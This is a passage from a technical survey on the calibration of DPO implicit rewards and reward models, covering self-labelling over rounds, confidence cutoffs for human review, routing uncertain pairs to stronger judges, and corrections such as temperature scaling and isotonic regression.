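A small margin also doesn't indicate whether the answers are good. Two excellent answers can have the same small margin as two poor ones, and the implicit reward isn't a reliable way to distinguish these pairs because it lacks the prompt-dependent constant. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that training data must include high-reward answers, because otherwise the data may not determine the reward for such answers.

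### Labelling new pairs with the model's own reward

DICE, the method by Chen and colleagues, ranks 16 of a model's own answers to each prompt and trains the model on the best and worst, so the ranking both selects answers and labels them. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both already tuned with DPO on UltraFeedback. Each round trained on 9,600 pairs, including some original UltraFeedback pairs to limit the influence of faulty labels. The best share of original pairs was 50% for Zephyr and 10% for Llama 3.

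DICE uses only order in practice, although its ranking includes a length penalty that could make scale matter. DICE chooses the penalty that brings the average length gap between winners and losers closest to zero. If all rewards were five times too large, the chosen penalty would also be five times as large, and the ranking would stay the same.

At 0.023 per character, the penalty brought the average length gap to −21 characters. The next table shows how it affected Zephyr after one round without original pairs:

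| Penalty per character | Length-adjusted win rate | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.9 | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.4 | 876 |

The model's win rate was 12.7 before this round, so almost all of the improvement depended on correcting the length bias. Too strong a correction removed most of the improvement.

On 500 pairs from the first round, the implicit reward's labels agreed with GPT-4o only 69.8% of the time, though an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data did worse, at 62.4%. The comparison may have favoured the implicit reward because the pairs came from DICE's own dataset, which contains the answers that the implicit reward separates most clearly after the length penalty.

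*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts with 2,000 labelled UltraFeedback pairs and has a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model label its own answers to the remaining prompts. In each pair, the method labels the answer with a preference confidence above 0.5 as preferred. To limit errors, it smooths the labels of the pairs with the lowest confidence, which make up a fixed percentage of the total. Both steps depend only on the order of the confidences, so uniform overconfidence wouldn't change the labels or the pairs chosen for smoothing. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.6% to 15.4%.

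### How overconfidence could compound over rounds

Labelling by order treats every preference as certain. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and the model has learned a confidence of 0.70 in A. It labels A as the winner every time, so the ideal margin in the next round is infinite. If the model had mistakenly favoured B with a confidence of 0.55, the next round would push it toward certainty in B.

Drawing each label at random according to the confidence would avoid this, because A would win 70% of the time and the ideal confidence would stay at 0.70. The evaluator must still use the right reference model, because these methods usually train each round against the previous round's model. After one human-labelled round and two self-labelled ones, the three margins of 0.85 add up to 2.54. The final model's confidence would then be 0.93 if measured against the original reference.

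*TPMM-DPO* (2026) also warns that errors from noisy labels can accumulate as the reference model changes. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more favourable theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They study a model whose reward is its own log-probability, without a reference model in the ratio, and prove that repeated rounds can overcome a poor start. But they define failure as the model giving its own most likely answer a probability of at most one half, a criterion with no direct connection to what people prefer. With a KL coefficient of 1, each ideal round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. A 60 to 40 split between two answers becomes 69 to 31, then 84 to 16, then 96 to 4, even if the second answer is better.

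### What happened over several rounds

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in a study of self-rewarding models, attribute declining results to overconfident labels and accumulated bias. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of about 7 billion parameters, which labelled the best and worst of five answers by implicit reward. CREAM is their correction. It softens the labels according to how consistently the current model and the previous one rank the same answers. The table compares these runs with DICE:

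| Method and model | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, Zephyr | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| DICE, Llama 3 | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| Plain self-labelling, Llama 2 | Accuracy on five tasks | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 | |
| CREAM, Llama 2 | Accuracy on five tasks | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 | |
| Plain self-labelling, Llama 3 | Accuracy on five tasks | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | |
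| CREAM, Llama 3 | Accuracy on five tasks | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | |

The declines are consistent with compounding overconfidence, but none of these results measures calibration, and other explanations are plausible. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed to the drop in DICE's third round. Llama 3 also got worse in the third round when it labelled answers using a written judging prompt, so the problem isn't specific to implicit rewards.

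In the *CREAM* experiments, the first implicit reward compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model before it. No preference labels had gone into that reward, so the labels it produced may have been poor from the start. The rankings were also unstable. After the first round of plain self-labelling, Llama 3 kept the order of only 39% of answer pairs and picked the same best and worst answers in just 3% of cases. If overconfidence had simply entrenched the model's early preferences, the rankings should have been much more stable.

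Softer labels did help. With many such labels, CREAM's loss makes the ideal confidence equal to the measured consistency, which was 0.73 for Llama 3 after the first round and 0.92 after the second. A fixed amount of smoothing, chosen by search, gave Llama 2 a score of 49.9 in the second round, close to CREAM's 50.5. But consistency only measures agreement between two versions of one model, which can share mistakes. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-made labels with labels from an external reward model, improved with the tasks' correct answers, Llama 2 scored 59.4.

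## Does miscalibration hide cases that people should review?

Overconfidence hides contested cases if people review only cases where the model's confidence is below a fixed threshold. If they instead review a fixed share of cases, starting with the least confident, uniform overconfidence doesn't change which cases they see, because the order stays the same. Neither policy catches wrong answers to which the model assigns high confidence, and results from explicit reward models and AI judges suggest that these errors are a more serious problem than hidden contested cases.

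### From costs to a cutoff

Suppose a system will use whichever of two answers its reward model favours, and the model's confidence in that answer is p. If p is accurate, the choice is wrong with probability 1 − p. A reviewer would correct a wrong choice, but reviewing takes time. A review is worth its cost when

(1 − p) × (cost of an error) > cost of a review,

so p must be below 1 − (cost of a review)/(cost of an error). If an error costs as much as four reviews, people should review every case with a confidence below 75%.

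Laidlaw and Russell prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) that the best rule for a yes-or-no decision like this is a cutoff on the probability. They calculate the cutoff from four costs, one for each combination of choice and truth. With the costs above, their formula also gives 75%. This cutoff is optimal only when applied to the true probability, so a distorted confidence needs a different one.

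### A 75% cutoff on distorted confidences

Suppose training has doubled all the log-odds, as some weights based on the model's own confidence do in the ideal case. When the model's confidence is 75%, the doubled log-odds are 1.10 and the true log-odds are 0.55, which means that 63% of people agree. The 75% cutoff therefore works like a 63% cutoff, and reviewers don't see the cases on which 63% to 75% of people agree. The 70-of-100 pair is one of these cases, because the model's confidence in it is now 84%.

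The next table assumes that an error costs four reviews and that the majority's share is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across cases:

| Model's log-odds | True agreement at a confidence of 75% | Cases reviewed | Average cost per case, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice too large | 63% | 27% | 0.80 |
| Correct | 75% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Half the correct size | 90% | 80% | 0.84 |
| A third of the correct size | 96% | 93% | 0.93 |

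Reviewing everything would give an expected loss of 1.00, and so would reviewing nothing. Doubling the log-odds raises the loss by only 7%, because the cases that then go unreviewed are ones where a review was barely worthwhile. For the 70% pair, the expected loss from an error is equivalent to 1.2 reviews, so skipping the review increases the expected loss by 0.2.

The loss is much larger when errors are serious. If preventing one error is worth 100 reviews, the right cutoff is 99%, but doubled log-odds make it act like a cutoff of 91%. Nobody then reviews a case on which 91% of people agree, even though the expected harm from an error is about nine times the effort of a review.

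Underconfidence causes the opposite problem. In the ideal case, a constant focal weight with γ = 2 divides the log-odds by three, so a 90% preference gets a confidence of 0.68. Reviewers would see 93% of cases instead of 50%. If they had time for only half and took cases as they arrived, many contested cases would wait behind clear ones.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of needless reviews in content moderation. The study tested ways to decide when a person should review a language model's ruling on a text or video, assuming that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error. GPT-4o mini made about 900 rulings, of which 150 were wrong. A cutoff on the gap between the model's two most probable labels sent 331 rulings to review, and the published scores imply that about 214 of those reviews were needless. At the assumed costs, the 331 reviews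 alone cost more than all 150 errors.

A small model trained to predict errors from several signals sent only 148 rulings to review and caught about 105 errors instead of 117. The paper reports that this cut costs from $132 to $38, but its formula counts errors twice by adding the cost of each missed error and subtracting the cost of each caught one. If each error is counted once, the cost falls by about 43% and is only about 7% lower than with no review. Bachar and colleagues calculated the reported costs from existing labels, without live reviewers.

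### Reviewing the least confident 10%

A team with limited time can instead review the 10% of pairs whose margins are closest to zero. In all four rows of the example table above, these are the pairs on which 50% to 55% of people agree. Multiplying every margin by the same number doesn't change which pairs the team reviews.

Distortions that vary between pairs do change the selection. Implicit rewards add up over tokens, so pairs of long answers tend to have larger margins, and a quota could fill up with pairs of short answers. A quota also stays the same however many cases deserve review. In the example, half of the cases deserve review, so a 10% quota leaves out at least four in five of those.

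*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) uses this kind of ranking to choose which pairs to label. It ranks unlabelled pairs by DPO's implicit reward margin, because a single margin gives little guidance on its own. It cites a 2022 finding that, for preference models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters, accuracy roughly followed the logistic function of the margin, which is encouraging for explicit models on familiar data.

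Active selection has an uncertain benefit even for choosing training pairs, which is a different test from catching errors. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random selection with an active method for online DPO, using labels from a judge model, and found that random selection was a strong competitor. The active method first looks for uncertainty and then picks the pairs with the largest implicit margins, whereas a reviewer looking for contested cases would want the pairs with the smallest margins.

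### Disagreement or ignorance?

A confidence near 50% can mean that people disagree about which answer is better (aleatoric uncertainty), or that the model hasn't learned which one they prefer (epistemic uncertainty). *RewardUQ* explains that the Bradley-Terry model represents disagreement only as randomness in people's labels. The reward itself is a fixed number, so any uncertainty about it is epistemic.

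A margin of zero is correct when people are evenly split between two answers. The margin is also zero under the conditions of Razin and colleagues' theorem about unseen tokens, even if everyone prefers the same answer. A reviewer therefore can't tell the two cases apart from the margin alone.

The difference affects how much a review helps. The cost rule assumes that the reviewer corrects the mistake, which is reasonable if the model lacks a fact that the reviewer can check. But if 70% of people prefer A and the rest prefer B, a randomly chosen reviewer's choice will match the next user's preference only 58% of the time, while using A without a review would match it 70% of the time. When people disagree like this, it may be better to ask several reviewers, set a policy, or have the model ask the user what they want.

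Bachar and colleagues separate some of these cases by letting the moderation model give two kinds of inconclusive answer. Cases with unclear evidence go to a senior reviewer, while cases the rules don't cover prompt a change to the guidelines or further training.

A 50% confidence can also hide two groups that are each sure of opposite preferences. Parappan and Henao train a model that takes the annotator's value group as an input and gives each group its own temperature. Such a model can produce a separate confidence for each group, and a large gap between these confidences would suggest a conflict of values.

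Some pairs of responses may not be comparable. Zhou and colleagues note in *DPO Unchained* that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent a person declining to choose, because the probabilities of choosing each response must add up to one.

Evidence from image recognition suggests that one score can't distinguish ambiguous cases from unfamiliar ones. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for photographs of facial expressions. Both estimates correlated with annotators' disagreement, the aleatoric at 0.66 and the epistemic at 0.59. Either score could find ambiguous faces, but the paper concludes that no single number can separate them from unfamiliar images.

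### Do small margins reveal contested pairs?

For explicit reward models, the most direct test found that they don't. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a hand-checked sample, the most common cause was how much detail people wanted, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about taste or an unclear request rather than noise.

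They then trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and checked whether small margins identified the pairs with strongly diverging preferences. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5:

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
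| Bradley-Terry, every annotator's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance for each answer | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five ratings | | 0.648 |

The ordinary margins did slightly worse than guessing. This may be partly because pairs that annotators agreed were ties also have small margins. A review policy based on these margins would have devoted much of the review effort to ties and missed many pairs on which people strongly disagreed.

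Models that predict a range of rewards did better, but still not well. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this approach with Llama 3 models that output a standard deviation as well as a score. Zhang and colleagues did not test implicit rewards, which come without a standard deviation.

### Would giving contested pairs less weight make them harder to find?

Miscalibration probably would hide some cases that people should review, but this is an inference, because no published experiment appears to have tested it. Suppose a developer measures agreement with a separate panel and gives contested pairs less weight. The ideal margins stay the same, but a limited network's confidence on contested pairs moves closer to its confidence on clear ones.

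In the earlier example of a network that can't tell two groups of pairs apart, tripling the weight of the clear pairs raised its confidence on every pair from 0.75 to 0.825. If reviewers saw only pairs with confidence below 0.8, they would see every contested pair before that change and none after it.

Some datasets leave out contested pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 excluded samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues restored them for their study. Their comparison of training on majority labels with training on all labels is the closest evidence on the effect of such exclusions. Using all labels lowered average confidence on MultiPref pairs that annotators agreed on from 0.79 to 0.67, so a fixed cutoff would probably send more pairs to review. The change in training didn't improve the AUROC, though. For a model with a single score per answer, contested pairs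 may already be so hard to find that down-weighting them does little further damage to the ranking.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar answers

High confidence is often justified on familiar data. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested reward models on six preference datasets and found that the models agreed closely with the annotations on pairs where their confidence was very high, even though their average accuracy differed.

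The danger comes from pairs unlike the training data. When Razin and colleagues reworded the answers in their personality test, the wrong answer got the higher implicit reward about 98% of the time. If the margin for such a pair is 3 in the wrong direction, the confidence is 0.95. People would not see the pair if they reviewed only those below 75% confidence, or only the least confident 10%. Halving all margins would lower the confidence to 0.82, still above the 75% cutoff.

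Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens with other kinds of model, including an 8-billion-parameter explicit reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). They accepted the reward model's choice when its scores for the two responses differed by at least 4, and otherwise asked GPT-6. This combination was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on RewardBench, but 6.7 points less accurate on JudgeBench, which tests difficult questions of correctness.

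The JudgeBench result implies many confident errors. The system accepted the reward model's choice on about 91 of 270 pairs and lost a net 18 correct answers, so at least 20% of the accepted choices were wrong. A gap of 4, read as a Bradley-Terry margin, means a confidence of at least 98%.

JEV, the main judge studied, is a commercial system that returns a probability for each verdict without writing any text. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, its error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborately written and 7.9% when the worse answer was. On 200 long answers with no reference text to check them against, its average confidence was 0.91 but its accuracy was 53.5%. Its confidence on those answers was useless for finding errors at any cutoff.

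### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge

To catch such errors, a system needs a measure of how unfamiliar a pair is, separate from the margin. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built such a measure for an explicit pairwise reward model, which takes a prompt and both answers and outputs a single preference score. They trained the reward model from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2, each in both orders.

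Their method is the spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP). Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch the differences between inputs, which helps keep distances inside the network meaningful. The final layer then uses fixed random numbers to turn the network's representation of a pair into a long list of features, φ, and computes a raw preference score, g, from those features.

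After training, one more pass over the data records which feature directions the training pairs covered. The result is a matrix Σ, which is small in well-covered directions and large elsewhere. The uncertainty of a new pair is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ),

where λ is a scaling factor. It is close to 1 for a pair similar to the training data and grows as the pair becomes less familiar. The model's final score is g/u, so unfamiliar pairs also get smaller margins.

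The system sends a pair to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, when u exceeds a threshold. It ignores g in this decision because a stronger judge can supply missing knowledge but can't settle a real difference in taste.

Overconfidence can still affect how many pairs a fixed threshold sends to the judge. Each training pair contributes to the record of covered directions in proportion to σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), which is 0.21 at a confidence of 0.70 and 0.01 at 0.99. If the model is overconfident on its training pairs, they contribute less, so u rises and more pairs go to the judge.

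Xu and colleagues compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs. RM-Bench has 11,943, many of which pair a better answer with a more polished worse one:

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, routed by uncertainty | Accuracy, routed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 58 (1.9%) | 88.0 | 87.2 |
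| RewardBench | 274 (9.2%) | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 719 (24.1%) | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench | 1,270 (42.5%) | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 242 (2.0%) | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| RM-Bench | 1,285 (10.7%) | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 3,188 (26.7%) | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench | 5,270 (44.1%) | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

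Routing by uncertainty was more accurate than random routing at every budget. It also saved time, even though the judge took longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, it reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

Human reviewers could rarely review 40% of cases. When around 10% of pairs went to the judge, the method gained 38% of the possible improvement on RewardBench and 18% on RM-Bench. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more polished style, the model alone was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Sending 44% of all RM-Bench pairs to the judge raised this to 65.3%, well below the judge's own 78.9%. The model therefore had low uncertainty on many of the hard pairs it got wrong.

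The comparison with random routing shows that u contains useful information, but not that it works better than routing the cases with a small margin, which would have been the more demanding baseline.

They also used the system to train a language model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and the training method rewarded each answer according to how it compared with the other three. When the judge chose a winner, the system treated that preference as nearly certain, so a pair that splits people 70 to 30 could count as almost unanimous. The first two score columns are win rates, with AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for length, and MT-Bench is a rating out of ten:

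| Routing during training | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 7.65 |
| By uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.3 | 7.65 |
| By uncertainty | 9.0% | 28.9 | 26.3 | 7.63 |
| By uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.5 | 7.71 |
| At random | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.7 | 7.71 |
| At random | 9.3% | 27.7 | 25.1 | 7.41 |
| At random | 17.5% | 28.5 | 26.0 | 7.45 |

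Uncertainty routing helped much less than it did on the reward benchmarks. At the largest budget, it beat random routing by 1.3 points on Arena-Hard and 0.5 on AlpacaEval 2. At the smallest budget, random routing did better on MT-Bench.

Xu and colleagues used an explicit reward model and an AI judge, and they mention human annotators only as a possible extension. They avoided models that score one answer at a time because rewards include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which makes uncertainty about a single reward hard to interpret. For an implicit reward, measuring the uncertainty of the margin between two answers would avoid this problem.

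*ActiveDPO* (2025) does something similar for implicit rewards. It calculates how a small change to the network's parameters would affect the difference between the two rewards, then measures how poorly earlier labelled pairs covered the same directions of change. A large value means the implicit reward is probably inaccurate for that pair, even if the margin is large. The method uses these values to choose pairs for annotators to label for further training. It is an open question whether they would also catch confident errors in a review system.

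### Cutoffs set from people's labels

A team can also set the confidence cutoff by checking the model's judgments against people's, without assuming that its confidence is accurate. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for language models acting as judges. The user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people. The method starts with a very strict cutoff on a human-labelled sample and gradually lowers it. At each step, it calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement among the accepted cases, and it stops before the bound exceeds 15%.

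Suppose people disagree with 20 of 200 accepted verdicts. The observed disagreement rate is 10%, and the 90% upper bound is about 13%, so the cutoff passes. If the judge is uniformly overconfident, the method just chooses a higher cutoff.

Jung and colleagues tested their method on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, using 500 labelled examples and three AI judges in sequence, from cheapest to strongest. The method accepted a verdict in 63% of cases and met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Using GPT-4's unadjusted confidence with a cutoff of 0.85 accepted 95% of cases but met the target in only 0.1% of splits. This is the clearest evidence here that miscalibration can make a review cutoff unreliable, although it concerns AI judges.

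The method also uses a better confidence measure, which shows the judge a few past choices by each of five annotators, one annotator at a time, and averages the five predictions. For GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, this reduced ECE from 0.217 to 0.095. On Chatbot Arena, the judges tended to abstain on cases where people also disagreed. On average, 82% of people sided with the majority on those cases, compared with 90% on the cases the judges decided. Simulating several annotators may explain why this measure follows disagreement better than the reward margins did in Zhang and colleagues' test.

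The guarantee applies to accepted cases on average. A target of 85% allows 15% of accepted verdicts to be wrong, and those errors could all concern one unfamiliar topic. The guarantee held when the test answers came from chatbots that weren't in the labelled sample, but a larger change in the kind of question could make it fail.

Li and colleagues show how much the right cutoff can vary. JEV could decide every RewardBench pair itself and stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy. To stay that close on other datasets, it needed a cutoff of 0.80 on a factual question set and 0.99 on JudgeBench, where it had to defer on 90% of pairs. With about 100 labels, choosing the cutoff from measured accuracy alone carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points. Allowing for sampling error cut that risk to about 5%.

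### Giving the hard cases to people

Some projects already divide labelling between people and AI. *VA-Judger* (2026), which trains a reward model for videos with sound, ran a pilot on 200 hard pairs, meaning pairs of similar overall quality, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people only 60% of the time. People then labelled all 9,146 hard pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human labels to guide an AI annotator, and reports that the guided annotator agrees with verified labels more often than AI annotation alone.

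These projects show that people can add information where AI labels are weak, but neither used an implicit reward to choose the cases. No study from 2026 appears to have tested using DPO margins to trigger live human review.

Reviewers can look for confident errors by also checking a random sample of the cases above the confidence cutoff. If 2% of those cases are wrong, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one error. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find any particular mistake, but it doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so an overconfident error is as likely to be sampled as any other case above the cutoff.

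## Can the confidence of an implicit reward be corrected?

An evaluator can easily correct uniform overconfidence by collecting a few hundred fresh human labels and dividing every margin by one number fitted to them. Errors that depend on the kind of answer need a more detailed correction, and no rescaling can fix pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Some training methods are meant to produce calibrated rewards, but their published tests don't measure preference confidence.

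### Turning 85% back into 70%

Temperature scaling divides every margin by a number T, which the evaluator fits on labelled pairs held out from training. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer a confidence of 85% in each of 1,000 pairs, and people choose that answer in 700 of them. The log-odds are 1.735 for 85% and 0.847 for 70%, so T = 1.735/0.847 = 2.05. The same temperature lowers a confidence of 95% to 81% and one of 60% to 55%.

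When confidences vary, the evaluator picks the T with the lowest log loss on the held-out pairs. For a DPO model, this is equivalent to finding the β that minimises the held-out DPO loss, because dividing the margin by 2.05 is the same as scoring with β = 0.049 instead of 0.1. This doesn't change the language model.

The correction matters for rules that use a fixed cutoff. If a rule sends people every pair with confidence below 75%, they would see the 70-of-100 pair at its corrected confidence of 70%, but not at the original 85%. Rules that use only the order of responses, such as best-of-n selection, give the same results with or without the correction.

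The labelled pairs used to fit the temperature must be new to the model. The models that Razin and colleagues trained ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly, so a temperature fitted on those pairs would have left nearly every confidence close to 1.

### Fitting a curve

Isotonic regression replaces the single number with a curve. It sorts the pairs by confidence and finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the observed outcomes. If a higher confidence level has a lower win rate than the one before it, the method merges the two levels and assigns both their average win rate.

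In the earlier example with three bins, the average confidences were 58%, 74% and 92%, while the favoured answers won 55%, 67% and 77% of the time. If every pair has its bin's average confidence, the best single temperature is 1.83. It changes the confidences to 54%, 64% and 79%, and lowers ECE from 0.066 to 0.017. Isotonic regression matches the win rates exactly.

That flexibility has drawbacks. If the top bin's favoured answers had won only 64% of the time, the method would have merged the top two bins at 66%, and a reviewer could no longer tell which pairs in those bins were less certain. The evaluator also has to enter each pair in both orders, because otherwise the corrected confidences in A over B and in B over A may not add up to one. Temperature scaling guarantees that they do.

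### What each correction can undo

The right correction depends on how training distorted the margins. The first five rows of this table assume many labels and a flexible model:

| Distortion | Correction |
|---|---|
| Constant focal weight, γ = 2 (log-odds divided by three) | Temperature of 1/3 |
| Dr.DPO, β′ = 2 (log-odds doubled) | Temperature of 2 |
| Required margin, δ = 1 | A curve |
| Triple weight on pairs that a refusal won | Subtract 1.10 from every refusal's reward |
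| Separate β for each pair | Score each pair with its own β |
| Contested and clear pairs given the same confidence | None based on the margin |
| Some comparisons reversed | None based on the margin |

Correcting for a required margin takes a curve rather than a single temperature, because the distortion shrinks as preferences get stronger. At δ = 1, the right temperature would be 1.84 for a 55% preference, 1.69 for 70% and 1.41 for 90%. Focal loss also has an exact formula for recovering the preference probabilities, so it needs no fitted curve if training reached the ideal margins.

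When refusals' wins are given triple weight, the correction has to depend on which kinds of responses are being compared. In the earlier example, the model's confidence in a good answer over a refusal fell from 0.73 to 0.475, and no temperature can bring it back above 0.5. Subtracting log 3, or 1.10, from the refusal's reward restores 0.73, while pairs of two refusals need no change. A developer who knows how the wins were weighted can calculate such shifts without labels. For a network with limited capacity, the calculated shift is approximate, and it would be safer to fit one on labelled pairs of an answer and a refusal.

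A network that gives contested and clear pairs the same confidence is harder to correct. In the earlier example, a fitted temperature would lower its confidence from 0.825 to 0.75. The model would then be calibrated on average, but still wrong by 0.15 on every pair, because the true rates are 0.6 and 0.9.

A toy example from Gopalan and colleagues shows why some reversals cannot be corrected. Trained on the lopsided data, the model prefers the first answer to the third with a confidence of 0.73, and the third to the second with the same confidence. The true rates are 0.73 and 0.12. Any function of the confidence gives both comparisons the same value, so it cannot match both true rates.

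A correction can even hide such a failure. In Razin and colleagues' personality test, the implicit rewards were right on all the original wordings and about 2% of the new ones. On an equal mix, they would be right about 51% of the time, so the fitted temperature would be very large and every confidence would be near 0.51. ECE would then be close to zero, and only a proper loss would show that the score was useless.

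### How many labels does a correction need?

Fitting a single temperature takes few labels. If all the pairs have the same confidence and people agree with the model on 70% of them, the standard error of the corrected confidence is 4.6 percentage points with 100 labels, 2.0 with 500 and 1.4 with 1,000. Fitting a curve with ten levels takes roughly ten times as many labels for the same precision at each level, and fitting a separate shift for each type of answer takes enough labeled pairs of that type.

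As with classifiers, one randomly chosen person's judgement per pair is enough, whereas majority votes would make the fitted temperature too low.

### Process reward models as a test case

No published study appears to have compared these corrections on DPO margins. The best measurements come from process reward models, which score partly finished solutions. Developers often interpret such a score as the probability that continuing from that point leads to a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* tested this interpretation by having language models continue each partial solution eight times and counting how many continuations reached the correct answer.

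The scores overestimated the chance of success. For the main model tested, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, depending on which of six language models wrote the solutions. On 60 harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. One reason is that the chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution, and the reward model has no information about that.

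The study's remedy is to fine-tune the reward model with quantile regression, which predicts a range of success rates. For a prediction r and an observed success rate p, the loss for quantile q is

q × max(0, p − r) + (1 − q) × max(0, r − p).

At q = 0.1, the loss for overestimating is nine times the loss for underestimating by the same amount, so the best prediction is one that the true rate falls below 10% of the time. The fine-tuned model predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles.

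With the 50% quantile as the score, ECE fell to between 0.09 and 0.15 on MATH500 and to 0.10 or less on AIME. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression did worse. They often helped with weak language models, whose chances of success the reward model overestimated almost everywhere, but they typically failed on AIME after being fitted on easier problems. Both methods apply one curve to every score, while the fine-tuned model can take the question and the stage of the solution into account.

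The averages make the improvement look more impressive than it is in some cases. The lowest ECE, 0.004, was for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on AIME. The model solves only 0.4% of those problems, so predicting near-certain failure is enough for a low ECE. When every confidence bin is weighted equally, the error on MATH500 rose slightly for two of the six language models.

### Setting sample budgets

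The same study used the corrected scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each sample is correct with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one correct solution is

N = log(1 − C)/log(1 − p), rounded up.

For a 99% chance of at least one correct sample (C = 0.99), 2 samples are enough if each has a probability p = 0.9 of being correct, but 44 are needed if p = 0.1. If the score is 0.9 but the true probability is 0.1, two samples include a correct one only 19% of the time.

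In the experiment, the number of samples was capped at 64. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Language model and test | One sample | 64 samples | Budget from raw score | Budget from corrected score | Average samples, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B), MATH500 | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), MATH500 | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 23 |
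| Qwen2.5 (7B), MATH500 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 15 |
| R1-Qwen (7B), AIME | 14.1 | 26.7 | 14.3 | 18.0 | 62 |

The raw scores led to an average of about one sample per problem, which lost almost all the benefit of sampling. On MATH500, the corrected scores kept most of that benefit with a quarter to two thirds of the samples. On AIME, the last model did much worse than with 64 samples despite using nearly as many, though the 64-sample result comes from a single run on 60 problems.

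Calibration was only part of the change, because the corrected budgets also used the cautious 10% quantile. But even the 90% quantile often gave reasonably high accuracy with large savings, so the cautious quantile alone doesn't explain the result.

The uncorrected score still determined which sample was chosen, and it did this well. Another process reward model, ReasonEval, was better calibrated before any correction but worse at choosing. Using it to choose among 64 samples lowered R1-Qwen's accuracy on MATH500 from 75.6% to 62.8%.

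Quantile regression is hard to apply to preferences. It needs an observed rate for each case, which can be measured by automatically checking eight continuations. A preference pair with one label only has an outcome of 0 or 1, so a developer would need several people to judge each pair. Caution also works differently for preferences, because lowering the confidence in A raises the confidence in B, so a cautious correction moves the confidence toward 0.5 rather than down.

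### When the answers or the raters change

A correction is only as good as the match between the pairs used for fitting and those it will later judge. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* splits the error of a process reward into two parts:

(score − success rate of the model behind the training data) + (that success rate − success rate of the model now in use).

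The first part was small on average for familiar problems but much larger for a type of geometry problem left out of training. The second part appeared when a weaker language model finished the solutions, and the scores were then too high even on familiar problems.

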